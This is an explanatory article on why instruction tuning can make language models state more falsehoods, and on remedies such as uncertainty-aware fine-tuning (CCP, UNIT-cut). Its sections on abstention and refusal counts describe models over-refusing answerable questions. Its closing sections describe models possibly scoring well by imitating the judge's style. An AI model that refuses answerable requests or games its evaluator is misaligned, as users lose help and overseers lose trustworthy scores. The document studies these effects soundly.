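# The trade-off between helpfulness and truthfulness in instruction-tuned language models, and uncertainty-aware fine-tuning as a remedy

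## How instruction tuning works and how helpfulness and truthfulness are measured

Instruction tuning turns a language model that has only learned to continue text into an assistant. Developers train the model on pairs of instructions and good answers until it answers requests with full, well-organised replies. Several experiments have found that this training also leads the model to state more falsehoods, which researchers describe as a trade-off between helpfulness and truthfulness. One family of remedies, uncertainty-aware fine-tuning, measures how unsure the model is about individual facts and changes the training answers accordingly.

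In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) asked a small instruction-tuned model for "a bio of Maja Jager". It wrote four fluent paragraphs about a Swedish singer, born in Stockholm on March 17, 1989, who won the Swedish version of "The Voice", came tenth at Eurovision and worked with the Red Cross. Maja Jager is actually a Danish archer, born in December 1991. An automatic fact-check found 1 true claim in the answer and 21 false ones. Most hallucinations, meaning false claims stated as fact, are mixed with more true claims than that. Asked about the Brandenburg Gate, the same model correctly described a neoclassical monument in Berlin, then falsely added that it was white marble and commemorated the Peace of Westphalia. The tone of the answer is the same throughout, so a reader cannot tell the true parts from the invented ones.

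### From base model to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model also picks up facts, and those it can produce from its weights, without looking anything up, are its parametric knowledge. This knowledge is always incomplete, and some of it is false. Nobody can inspect it directly, so researchers estimate it by asking the base model the same question in several wordings, or from token probabilities, as with claim-conditioned probability (CCP), a measure of how uncertain a model is about one claim.

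After pretraining, instruction tuning gives the model instructions with example answers and adjusts its weights to make each token of those answers more probable. This procedure doesn't separate an answer's style from its facts, so an example biography teaches the model to write in tidy paragraphs and also makes it more likely to produce those particular dates and places. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. Its 65-billion-parameter model was tuned on only 1,000 examples, and human raters found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. The raters were choosing the answer they preferred, however, so the result is better evidence about style than about facts.

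Two more stages usually follow instruction tuning. In preference training, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more probable. The reward may come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, published a checkpoint after each stage, and Becker and colleagues asked each one for 500 biographies. Evidence supported 30.7% of the claims in the answers the model gave after instruction tuning, 45.7% after preference training and 51.8% after reinforcement learning. The number of refusals also rose, from 9 to 200 to 229, so part of the gain probably comes from declining the obscure names. On a broader set of topics, the share of supported claims barely changed, from 77.9%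 at the first checkpoint to 78.5% at the last.

Experiments on the trade-off often leave out these later stages. Becker and colleagues tuned models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tuned models with 8 and 14 billion. Stopping after instruction tuning let both groups vary the training answers while keeping the rest of the setup fixed, but it also made their models less like a finished commercial assistant.

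### Three sets of training answers

LIMA is also the name of the 1,000 examples that Zhou and colleagues compiled. They took 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 examples from an older instruction dataset, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The answers are long and dense. Wu and colleagues counted about 44 atomic claims (single checkable statements) in each. One answer cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for the claim that glial cells in the brain migrate. Only 171 of the 1,022 entries in the copy Wu and colleagues used are plain requests for information. Much of the rest is stories, code, maths and reasoning.

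LFRQA is larger and much more factual. *RAG-QA Arena* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to test systems that search documents before they answer. Annotators saw a question and the relevant documents, with several short answers highlighted, and had to merge the highlighted answers into one coherent paragraph. An annotation failed if it left any of them out. For "why should a company go public?" the merged answer draws on three documents: the company raises money, its shares become easy to trade, and employees who hold options get richer. The full set has 26,000 questions in seven domains, including biomedicine, finance and technology. Wu and colleagues trained on about 14,000 of the question-answer pairs, with roughly nine claims per answer. The annotators could read the documents, but a model trained on only the question and answer has to produce the same niche details from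 its weights.

For OASST1, described in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) collected 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 volunteers. Becker and colleagues kept only the first question and answer of each English conversation, which leaves 3,468 pairs. These look more like everyday chatbot traffic, with requests for Python code and questions about what dark matter is or how much wood a woodchuck would chuck. The answers contain an average of 18.5 claims, and Becker and colleagues' pipeline classified 62% of the claims as requiring stored knowledge. The others restate the prompt, give opinions or follow from general reasoning.

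### Truthfulness, honesty, calibration and abstention

Truthfulness depends on whether a claim matches the facts. Suppose someone asks the model that wrote the invented biography for Jager's year of birth, and it answers "1989". She was born in 1991, so the claim is false, however the model arrived at it.

A model is honest when the certainty it expresses matches the certainty it has. Suppose the model is asked the same question ten times and gives the wrong year, 1989, twice and various other years the other eight times. Answering "1989" without qualification is then not honest, while "perhaps 1989, but I am not sure" is honest, though still wrong. If the model had given 1989 all ten times, the unqualified answer would also have been honest, though wrong. Wu and colleagues accept that, under this definition, a model can be honest in reporting false beliefs.

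Calibration is a property of many answers together. If a model gives the birth years of a hundred little-known athletes and marks each one "20% sure", it is well calibrated when about twenty of the years are right. A model can be honest but poorly calibrated, for example if it faithfully reports that it is 90% certain of each year but only half of them are right.

A model abstains when it declines to answer, for example by replying "I don't know when she was born." This reply gives no birth year, so it can't give a false one, but it doesn't help the person who asked. If the model would have given the right year, the reply is an over-refusal.

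### How "helpful" came to mean "detailed"

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic described the aims for an assistant as "helpful, honest, and harmless". OpenAI adopted the same three words in 2022 for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. All three are hard to measure. Honesty depends on what a model believes, which evaluators cannot observe directly, so they often measured truthfulness instead.

Researchers came to use detail as a proxy for helpfulness. When Zhou and colleagues selected Stack Exchange answers for LIMA, they removed any under 1,200 characters as one step in making the set conform to "the style of a helpful AI assistant". Wu and colleagues find the same preference in other work on instruction data, where one group selected for depth and detail and another found that longer training answers made better assistants. This preference isn't unreasonable, since people who ask about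 Paris generally want to know more than that it is the capital of France.

But a judge that favours full, well-presented answers can overlook errors. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model tuned on LIMA with one tuned on 1,000 school maths problems. GPT-4o judged their answers to maths questions, each of which has one right answer, using the comparison prompt from the LIMA study. It preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answers more often, although a significant number of them were incorrect.

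### Scoring a long answer

A long answer is rarely just true or false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so even the sentence is too coarse a unit. Their method goes one level down. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims. A search then retrieves passages for each claim from a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, and a language model decides whether the passages support it. The score of one answer y is

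f(y) = (number of claims in y that the source supports) ÷ (number of claims in y)

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same extraction and validation steps and the same ratio.

Shortened to ten claims, the Brandenburg Gate answer comes out like this:

| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| The gate is a neoclassical monument | yes |
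| It stands in Berlin | yes |
| Its construction ran from 1788 to 1793 | no |
| It commemorates the Peace of Westphalia | no |
| Its material is white marble | no |
| It has four fluted columns | no |
| It is a symbol of German unity | yes |
| Important historical events took place there | yes |
| It is one of Berlin's best-known landmarks | yes |
| It is popular with tourists | yes |

Six of the ten claims have support, so the answer scores 60%. Most of the six would be true of many monuments, while the four unsupported claims are the specific details a reader might have wanted. The formula weighs all ten equally. Adding two more safe claims would raise the score to 8 out of 12, or 67%, and cutting the answer to its first claim would raise it to 100%. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures precision, the share of the answer's claims that are right, and ignores what the answer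 omits. They advise reporting the number of claims and the rate of abstention alongside the score.

The method also assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but evaluators still have to decide how to score refusals and claims that the source doesn't settle. The full Brandenburg Gate answer had 7 true claims, 6 false ones and 2 that the evidence neither confirmed nor refuted. Becker and colleagues drop such claims, which gives 7 out of 13, or 54%. Min and colleagues' annotators would normally mark a claim with no backing in Wikipedia as not supported, which gives 7 out of 15, or 47%. Min and colleagues leave refusals out of the average, while Becker and colleagues count each one as fully supported, which raises the score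 of a model that often declines to answer.

Checking by hand cost Min and colleagues about $4 per answer, so later studies mostly rely on software. The best automatic estimates of a model's overall score came within 2 percentage points of the human score, but individual verdicts were less reliable, and the best checker varied with the model under test. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the checker and instructed it to rely on the retrieved passages and its own "latest knowledge". Their scores therefore depend slightly on the checker's own knowledge, so it seems unwise to read much into a gap of a point or two between models.

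### The prompts and the informativeness judge

Biography, one of two prompt sets that recur in this research, comes from Min and colleagues and asks for a "bio" of each of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages. In their original tests on a smaller group of people, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known names to 16% for the rarest. Scores also fell from the beginning of an answer to its end, so longer answers tend to contain a larger share of less reliable text. Min and colleagues suggest two likely reasons for this decline: the facts that come first, such as nationality and profession, are also the most common in pretraining text, and early mistakes lead to later ones.

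WildHalu is broader than Biography. It comes from *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), which extracted 7,917 names from real conversations with chatbots, including names of people, places, products, drugs and software. The prompt is "In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about [entity]?" Only about half of the entities (52%) are absent from Wikipedia, though Wu and colleagues describe them all that way. The evidence for all of them comes from web search. Wu and colleagues use a sample of 500, as do Becker and colleagues. WildHalu is also easier than Biography, since 76.6% of the claims made by Becker and colleagues' ordinary instruction-tuned model were supported on WildHalu, against 36.0% on Biography. Neither set tests questions that aren't about a single named thing.

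Wu and colleagues use GPT-4o as a judge to measure informativeness, meaning how much useful detail an answer gives. For each prompt, GPT-4o compares an answer from the model under test with one from a baseline model tuned on LIMA and picks the better one on helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. Its instructions include "Do not take correctness into consideration." GPT-4o is also instructed not to let length affect its verdict, which is hard to do while rewarding detail. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped. A model that wins once and ties once wins the pair, and the pair is a tie if each model wins once. The score is the win rate plus half the tie rate, so a model with 100 wins and 50 ties in 500 comparisons scores 25. A score of 50 means the model is level with the baseline.

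After training on LFRQA alone, Wu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 15.6 for informativeness and 50.2% for truthfulness on Biography. Adding LIMA, whose answers are more than five times as long, raised informativeness to 26.3 but lowered truthfulness to 46.8%, which looks like a trade-off between the two. The larger Qwen model does not show the same pattern, since adding LIMA lowered both its informativeness (47.5 to 36.3) and its truthfulness (49.6% to 44.6%).

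Telling the judge to ignore truth keeps the two measurements separate. Otherwise, a fall in truthfulness could show up as a fall in informativeness. But it also means that a false claim, such as the archer Maja Jager having a singing career, counts as depth and detail. A single correct sentence would have been more useful to someone who wanted to know about her, but it would probably lose on this measure.

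## The case that unfamiliar facts in training answers teach models to invent

Suppose an annotator looks up Maja Jager and writes a training answer that correctly gives 1991 as her year of birth. If the base model never learned that date, instruction tuning will still make "1991" more probable after that question. But when someone asks about another obscure athlete, the model can't repeat the annotator's search and can only copy the habit of supplying a year. On this account, even an entirely true training answer can cause hallucinations if it contains unfamiliar claims, meaning ones the base model doesn't reliably know.

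### The argument from imitation

Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, gave an early version of the argument. Behavior cloning means training a model to imitate an expert's demonstrations, and instruction tuning is one case of it. The expert may know something that the model does not. Call the missing fact h and the expert's answer x. The model has only its own probabilities for the possible values of h, so the closest imitation it can manage is

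P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Sampling an answer from this formula means drawing a value of h from the model's guesses and then writing as if the model had looked it up. If the model gives 1989 a probability of 20%, 1989 will appear in about a fifth of its answers, stated as confidently as the annotator stated 1991. The annotator never hedged, so a model that hedged would imitate the annotator less accurately.

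John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead developer of ChatGPT, brought the argument to a wider audience in a public lecture at UC Berkeley on April 19, 2023, available from Berkeley News as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, Schulman pictured the base model as a graph of facts, and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) as learning a function that reads answers off the graph. If the graph contains the genre of Star Wars, training the model to answer "sci-fi" teaches it to output facts from the graph. But training it to name the Han Solo spin-off film when "Solo" is missing from the graph teaches it to answer without having the fact. The people who write training answers can't see the graph, so they can't tell which of these behaviors an example will teach. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model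 trains on the output of a larger one, since the small model contains fewer facts.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, wrote out the argument within days and added a distinction between memorising and generalising. A model trained on an answer it doesn't know might memorise only that question and answer, which does little harm or good. But developers want instruction tuning to generalise to new questions, and a model that generalises from such an example learns to make things up.

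Readers of the post raised two objections. The first was that OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT showed instruction-tuned models hallucinating less than the base model. Those figures count details invented in tasks such as summarisation, where the prompt contains all the information needed, so they are weak evidence about facts recalled from memory. The second, stronger objection was that Schulman's picture assumes that the graph of facts stays fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, so training on the Han Solo question might just add the missing fact, and an experiment was needed to find out.

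### What happens when a model learns unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out which answers the base model knew before any training, they asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For every prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 more answers sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four categories.

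| Category | Base model's answers | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer is right with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer is right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Most probable answer is never right, but some sampled answers are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
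| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The Unknown label is fairly reliable, although a model could know a fact and still answer incorrectly 170 times. None of the models that Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned on a single category, or on the natural mix, got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

The training sets were all the same size but contained different proportions of Unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so a right answer had to come from pretraining. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data), when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. At that point, models trained with and without the Unknown examples were almost equally accurate. After 50 epochs, the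 model had learned all the training examples, and models trained on sets with Unknown facts were much less accurate than models trained on the same sets without them. Models trained only on known facts lost very little accuracy from the extra epochs, so long training was not harmful by itself.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear model, which explained 86% of the variation in accuracy (in percent):

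accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

Learning a set entirely of Unknown facts lowers accuracy by about 8 points, roughly as much as a set of known facts raises it. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were missing from the training data, though the coefficient was smaller, at −3.0. For example, training on the unknown locations of places can lead to wrong answers about who founded a company. This deals with the objection about changing all the weights. The model did eventually learn the missing facts, and its other answers got worse as it did.

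These results show less clearly that a model learns to invent. The fine-tuned model answered every test question, whether or not it knew the answer, so becoming more willing to guess would not have changed its score. The test can detect the loss of facts the model used to get right, and that loss was large. Training on Unknown facts alone for 50 epochs cut accuracy on HighlyKnown questions to 55.8%, from 95.6% at the early peak. A model that had only learned to guess when it didn't know should still have answered those questions correctly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan et al., 2026) attributes such losses to new facts interfering with old ones.

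In a smaller experiment in the same study that bears more directly on invention, Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half Unknown and replaced the answer to each Unknown question with "I don't know". With the original answers, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs. With the replacements, the model abstained on 41% of the test questions at the early peak and answered 61.8% of the rest correctly, and that accuracy was the same after 50 epochs. However, it answered only about 36% of all the questions correctly, compared with 43% for the model that always answered, so some of its abstentions were over-refusals.

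### Models copy the answers they saw for unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, designed their experiments around changing the labels. They reasoned that a model can't easily learn the right response to each unfamiliar example, but it can reduce its training error by learning what responses to unfamiliar examples are usually like. They call this a "blind guess" and define it as the single distribution over responses, independent of the question, that gives the lowest total training loss on the unfamiliar examples. They hypothesized that a fine-tuned model falls back on this guess whenever a question is unfamiliar.

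They tested the idea by training two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions. In the first model's training set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The second model's set had the same even spread for familiar questions, but the right answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's towards an even split between B and C. Only the unfamiliar examples differed between the training sets, so they must have caused the difference.

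A second test used TriviaQA, a set of short general-knowledge questions, to compare three models. The first was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more often as test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but attached to random questions, and it abstained at about the same rate whether or not it could answer the question. This suggests that adding "I don't know" answers to the training data isn't enough, and that they have to be paired with questions the particular base model can't answer.

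Reinforcement learning produced similar results. With a reward of +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong answer or an abstention, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. It abstained on them when the reward for abstaining was 0 instead of −3.

Kang and colleagues then applied the idea to long answers through the reward models that score a model's output during reinforcement learning. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's answers, which included highly rated facts that the reward model could not check. It then overrated claims about unfamiliar topics. They trained a second on answers from its own base model, which were mostly wrong on unfamiliar topics and so had low ratings, and it avoided this mistake. On biographies, 47% of the facts were true after ordinary instruction tuning. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53% with the first reward model and 64% with the second.

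Kang and colleagues' explanation covers questions that are entirely unfamiliar to the model, but they note that many real questions are only partly unfamiliar. Most instruction data is also only partly unfamiliar. For example, a training answer on glial cells might combine textbook biology with a citation to an obscure paper. Relabelling the whole answer as "I don't know" would remove the biology along with the citation.

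### Mixing detailed answers into the training data

Wu and colleagues tested answers of this mixed kind in a study released in February 2025 and revised that May. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on between 10% and 100% of LFRQA, whose answers annotators had put together from documents. They repeated each run with LIMA, the smaller set of long, dense answers, added to the training data. The Biography scores were as follows.

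| Share of LFRQA | Truthfulness, LFRQA only | Truthfulness, with LIMA | Informativeness, LFRQA only | Informativeness, with LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.5 | 51.0 | 22.1 | 34.7 |
| 40% | 53.4 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 29.9 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 44.3 | 16.8 | 30.1 |
| 100% | 50.2 | 46.8 | 15.6 | 26.3 |

Adding LIMA produces the trade-off at every share of LFRQA. At 10%, informativeness rises by 12.6 points and truthfulness falls by 5.5. WildHalu shows the same pattern, with truthfulness falling from 82.2 to 79.4 at the 10% share. The trade-off appears only when Wu and colleagues add LIMA or take claims out. Adding more LFRQA leaves both scores lower, so that comparison alone would suggest that helpfulness and truthfulness go together.

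LIMA could lower truthfulness because its answers contain many unfamiliar claims, or because they are very long and longer answers tend to be less accurate. Length can't easily explain the effect of LFRQA, since the model's answers became both less informative and less truthful. This fits the idea that unfamiliar claims lower truthfulness. However, the full LFRQA set has ten times as many training examples as the 10% sample, at the same number of epochs, so the amount of training could be part of the cause.

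Qwen2.5-14B, the other model in the study, fits the account less well. Its truthfulness on Biography was 41.1% with 10% of LFRQA and 49.6% with all of it, and its truthfulness on WildHalu hardly changed. Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker models are harmed more because more of the training data is unfamiliar to them. This is plausible when comparing an 8-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, but the Biography scores don't show that Qwen knew more about these people. Qwen was 15 points less truthful than Llama with 10% of LFRQA and about level with it on the full set. Adding LIMA did lower Qwen's truthfulness at every share of LFRQA, but its informativeness on Biography rose only at the 10% share, by 0.3 points.

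Changing the mix of datasets gives only indirect evidence, because length, style and subject matter change along with the number of unfamiliar claims. Editing the claims within a fixed set of answers is a cleaner test. When Wu and colleagues removed the least familiar claims this way, truthfulness rose for both models in every run.

### Changing only the share of familiar claims

Becker and colleagues (2026) varied the proportion of known claims while holding almost everything else constant. They took answers from OASST1 and counted a claim as known if the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, could recall it in response to differently worded questions. They then made three versions of the data, in which all, half or none of the claims that required stored knowledge were known. Claims that needed no stored knowledge stayed in every version. Each version had the same prompts, with 1,777 full answers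 and 302 refusals. The table gives the results for 500 biographies.

| Known claims in training | Claims per training answer | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The model trained only on known claims had the largest share of supported claims, by 12 points. Its lead was smaller on WildHalu, where 84.7% of its claims were supported, against 78.7% and 79.0% for the other two models. This experiment comes closest to directly testing the argument on realistic instruction data, though it covers one small model and one dataset.

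The version with no known claims (0%) did not do much worse than the half-and-half version (50%). That might seem surprising if unfamiliar claims teach a model to invent, but the way Becker and colleagues built the data probably explains it. For each answer, they kept as many claims as they could while meeting the target ratio. From an answer with nine known claims and two unfamiliar ones, the 100% version keeps the nine known claims, the 50% version keeps two of each, and the 0% version keeps only the two unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar claims are rarer than known ones in this dataset, so the 50% and 0% versions contain a similar number of them and differ mainly in how many known claims they include.

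This explanation assumes that the surrounding known claims offer little protection, but some evidence suggests otherwise. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with four attributes each, such as a university and a year of birth. They taught a model some of these facts by continuing its pretraining, so they knew which ones it had seen. Then they fine-tuned it on questions, replacing a growing share of the known facts about one attribute with facts it had not seen. Accuracy fell slowly at first, then sharply as the new facts came to dominate. When they also deleted the remaining known facts about that attribute, even a small number of new ones severely reduced accuracy.

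On that evidence, the 0% version should have done worse than the 50% version. One possible reason it didn't is that ordinary instruction data has no attribute for which every fact is new. Another is that Becker and colleagues, as they acknowledge, did not control the number of claims. The 0% version had the shortest training answers, and the model trained on it wrote shorter biographies, with about 19 checkable claims each compared with 22 for the 50% version. Shorter biographies tend to score higher, which could hide some additional harm. The same reasoning makes the main result look stronger, since the 100% version had the longest training answers and still scored higher.

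Refusals complicate the comparison behind the 12-point gap more than length does. All three models trained on the same number of refusals, yet the 100% version declined 214 biographies and the others declined 13 and 4. Kang and colleagues' TriviaQA results suggest why. The 100% version was trained only on refusals where the necessary facts were unfamiliar. The other two were also trained on confident answers full of unfamiliar facts, so their training data did not always pair unfamiliar facts with a refusal. The 100% version probably declined the more obscure people, which would raise the share of supported claims in the biographies it did write. Based on the shares in the table, it made about 2,500 unsupported claims, compared with roughly 6,500 for the 50% version. It also made about 1,600 fewer supported claims, a substantial loss for a user who wanted the biographies.

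### Whether early stopping avoids the harm

Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that developers can avoid the problem simply by stopping training early, if a model learns unknown facts slowly and they do harm only once it has learned them. Most instruction tuning already runs for only a few epochs, so the problem might hardly arise in practice.

However, three epochs were enough to cause harm in two later studies. Wu and colleagues trained for three epochs and cite their results against this objection. Dang and colleagues also used three by default, and when all the training facts about one attribute were new, the model's accuracy on facts it already knew about that attribute fell by more than half. Epoch counts are also hard to compare across studies, because learning rates, models and datasets all affect how much a model learns in one pass.

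Early stopping also requires a good stopping point. Gekhman and colleagues chose theirs by testing the model on short factual questions like those in the training data. A developer tuning an assistant on coding, stories and medical questions together may find that each has a different best stopping point, and Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well in such cases.

Even when well timed, early stopping seems to do more to protect the facts a model already knows than to discourage guessing. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with replaced answers, the model trained on the original answers had learned few of the unknown facts by the early peak, yet it answered every test question, while the model trained on "I don't know" already declined 41% of them. A model can learn a simple pattern, such as how to respond when it lacks an answer, in a few epochs, well before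 it memorises individual facts. In long answers that pattern probably includes how much detail to give, and stopping training before the model learned this would also lose much of what instruction tuning is for.

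## Removing what the model does not know from its training answers

If unfamiliar claims in training answers teach a model to make things up, one remedy is to remove those claims before training and keep the rest of each answer. This requires working out which claims the base model already knows. UNIT-cut estimates this from token probabilities, while Recall Rewrite tests the base model on every claim. FLAME avoids this step by having the base model write the answers.

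### Claim-conditioned probability

The simplest measure of familiarity is the probability that the model gives to the words of a claim, but a word can have a low probability for reasons unrelated to facts. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. A model writing about an artist's education may be unsure which kind of claim comes next, such as the field of study or the year of graduation. It may also be unsure about wording, such as "art" or "painting", or about the fact itself, such as whether the person studied painting, acting or sculpture. Only uncertainty about the fact suggests that the claim might be false.

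Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) tries to isolate that kind. For each token, the method takes the model's most probable alternatives, usually ten, and puts each one in the token's place. A small separate model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, then compares the new text with the original. If the new text implies the original, the alternative has the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the alternative makes the same type of claim with different content. If it does neither, it belongs to another type of claim and drops out. The score for a token is

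CCP(token) = P(alternatives with the same meaning) ÷ P(alternatives of the same claim type)

where the bottom line includes the alternatives from the top line. The uncertainty of a whole claim is

uncertainty(claim) = 1 − (product of CCP(token) over the claim's tokens)

Function words such as "the" always score 1, so they don't affect the product.

For example, a model might claim that Maja Jager is a "Danish archer". The probabilities here are made up, and each word is one token. For the first word, the model assigns 45% to "Danish", 5% to "Swedish" and 30% to "professional". "Professional" neither implies nor contradicts "Danish", so it is excluded, and the score is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. For the second word, the model assigns 36% to "archer", 6% to "bowman" and 28% to "singer". "Bowman" means the same as "archer", so their probabilities are added, and the score is 0.42 ÷ 0.70 = 0.6. The uncertainty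 of the claim is 1 − (0.9 × 0.6) = 0.46. Multiplying the raw probabilities of the two words would give an uncertainty of 0.84, much of it from wording and the order of the claims.

CCP ranks claims better than the alternatives that Fadeeva and colleagues tried, but not very well. They had four models write English biographies and checked the claims automatically against Wikipedia. CCP gave an unsupported claim a higher uncertainty than a supported one 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The figure was 54% to 64% for raw probabilities, and guessing would give 50%. On 100 claims that people had checked by hand, CCP's figure was 78%.

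In *Kernel Token Contradiction*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) compared several measures on the output of 16 models in four languages, and CCP still ranked best overall. But when they set the threshold so high that it caught at most a fifth of the false claims, only about 69% of the claims CCP flagged were false. Their own measure, which replaces the small inference model with statistics about neighbouring words in Wikipedia, reached 78% at the same setting. It added about 6% to generation time, compared with 46% for a version of CCP with similar overall accuracy. Speed matters less for editing training data, since a developer needs to score each answer only once.

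All these figures come from text that the models wrote. To edit training data, Wu and colleagues had to apply CCP to human-written text. A low token score then means that the base model would probably have written something contradictory at that point, which is close to what "unfamiliar" means. However, the model predicts each word from the human's earlier words, which can reveal the answer. Wu and colleagues give the example of a two-step sum, where a = 2 + 2 and b = a + 1. If an answer wrongly gives a as 3 and then b as 4, CCP may show high uncertainty for the first step and low uncertainty for the second. The same could happen with facts, since a model can predict much of the rest of Jager's career once the text says she is an archer. Wu and colleagues restrict CCP to requests for information, because the score makes little sense for stories, code or maths.

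### UNIT-cut

UNIT-cut is the method that Wu and colleagues built on this score. It has five steps:

1. A language model splits each training answer into atomic claims.
2. The base model's token probabilities give each claim a CCP uncertainty.
3. The quarter of claims with the highest uncertainty in the dataset count as uncertain.
4. GPT-4o writes a new answer from the remaining claims, with instructions to include all of them and add no other facts.
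5. Instruction tuning runs as usual on the new answers.

In the paper's example, a training answer says that Paris is the capital of France, has the Eiffel Tower and has a population of 2 million. The base model has the highest uncertainty about the population, so the new answer omits it and keeps the other two claims. An answer with no uncertain claims stays unchanged, and an answer with only uncertain claims becomes an apology. In LIMA, only the answers to the 171 plain requests for information go through this process.

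The cut-off is relative, so a quarter of the claims count as uncertain however much the base model knows. Wu and colleagues published the cut-offs as negative numbers, which appear to be the product of the token scores with a minus sign. If so, a LIMA claim counted as uncertain above about 0.96, and an LFRQA claim only above about 0.998. This would mean that at least a tenth of LFRQA's claims stayed in the training data even though LIMA's cut-off would have removed them. Wu and colleagues chose the top quarter for simplicity and note that other values would make the method more or less cautious.

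The table shows how UNIT-cut changed each score, in points, compared with training on the original answers. Each range covers four training sets that include from 10% to 100% of LFRQA.

| Model and data | Truthfulness, Biography | Truthfulness, WildHalu | Informativeness, Biography | Informativeness, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, LFRQA | +3.2 to +20.9 | +4.9 to +15.1 | −6.2 to −5.6 | −9.0 to −8.4 |
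| Llama 8B, LFRQA and LIMA | +10.3 to +17.5 | +1.9 to +13.3 | −17.5 to −11.7 | −15.4 to −8.9 |
| Qwen 14B, LFRQA | +4.9 to +14.3 | +1.1 to +2.5 | −10.4 to +2.7 | +5.3 to +8.9 |
| Qwen 14B, LFRQA and LIMA | +3.9 to +13.1 | +3.2 to +4.4 | −3.6 to +8.4 | −5.9 to +4.2 |

The largest gain in truthfulness came from Llama with 70% of LFRQA, from 49.2% to 70.0% on Biography. Its informativeness there fell by more than a third, from an already low 16.8 to 10.6. Llama's informativeness fell in every run, and furthest on Biography when the training data included LIMA's long answers.

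With LFRQA alone, Llama's gain in truthfulness on Biography was 3 points at the 10% share and about 20 points at the two largest shares. This fits the idea that unfamiliar claims in the extra LFRQA answers had been harming truthfulness. But Qwen's gain fell from 14.3 points at the 10% share to 4.9 with the full set, which that idea doesn't explain.

Qwen's informativeness is also puzzling, because it rose in 11 of the 16 comparisons although its training answers had lost a quarter of their claims. The rewriting may explain this. GPT-4o was told to make the new answers sound helpful, fluent and natural, and it also judged informativeness. A model that has learned to write like GPT-4o may score well when GPT-4o is the judge, which would hide some of the lost detail. Wu and colleagues compared the new answers with the originals, but a fairer baseline would be answers that GPT-4o had rewritten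 without removing anything.

### Answers from the base model itself

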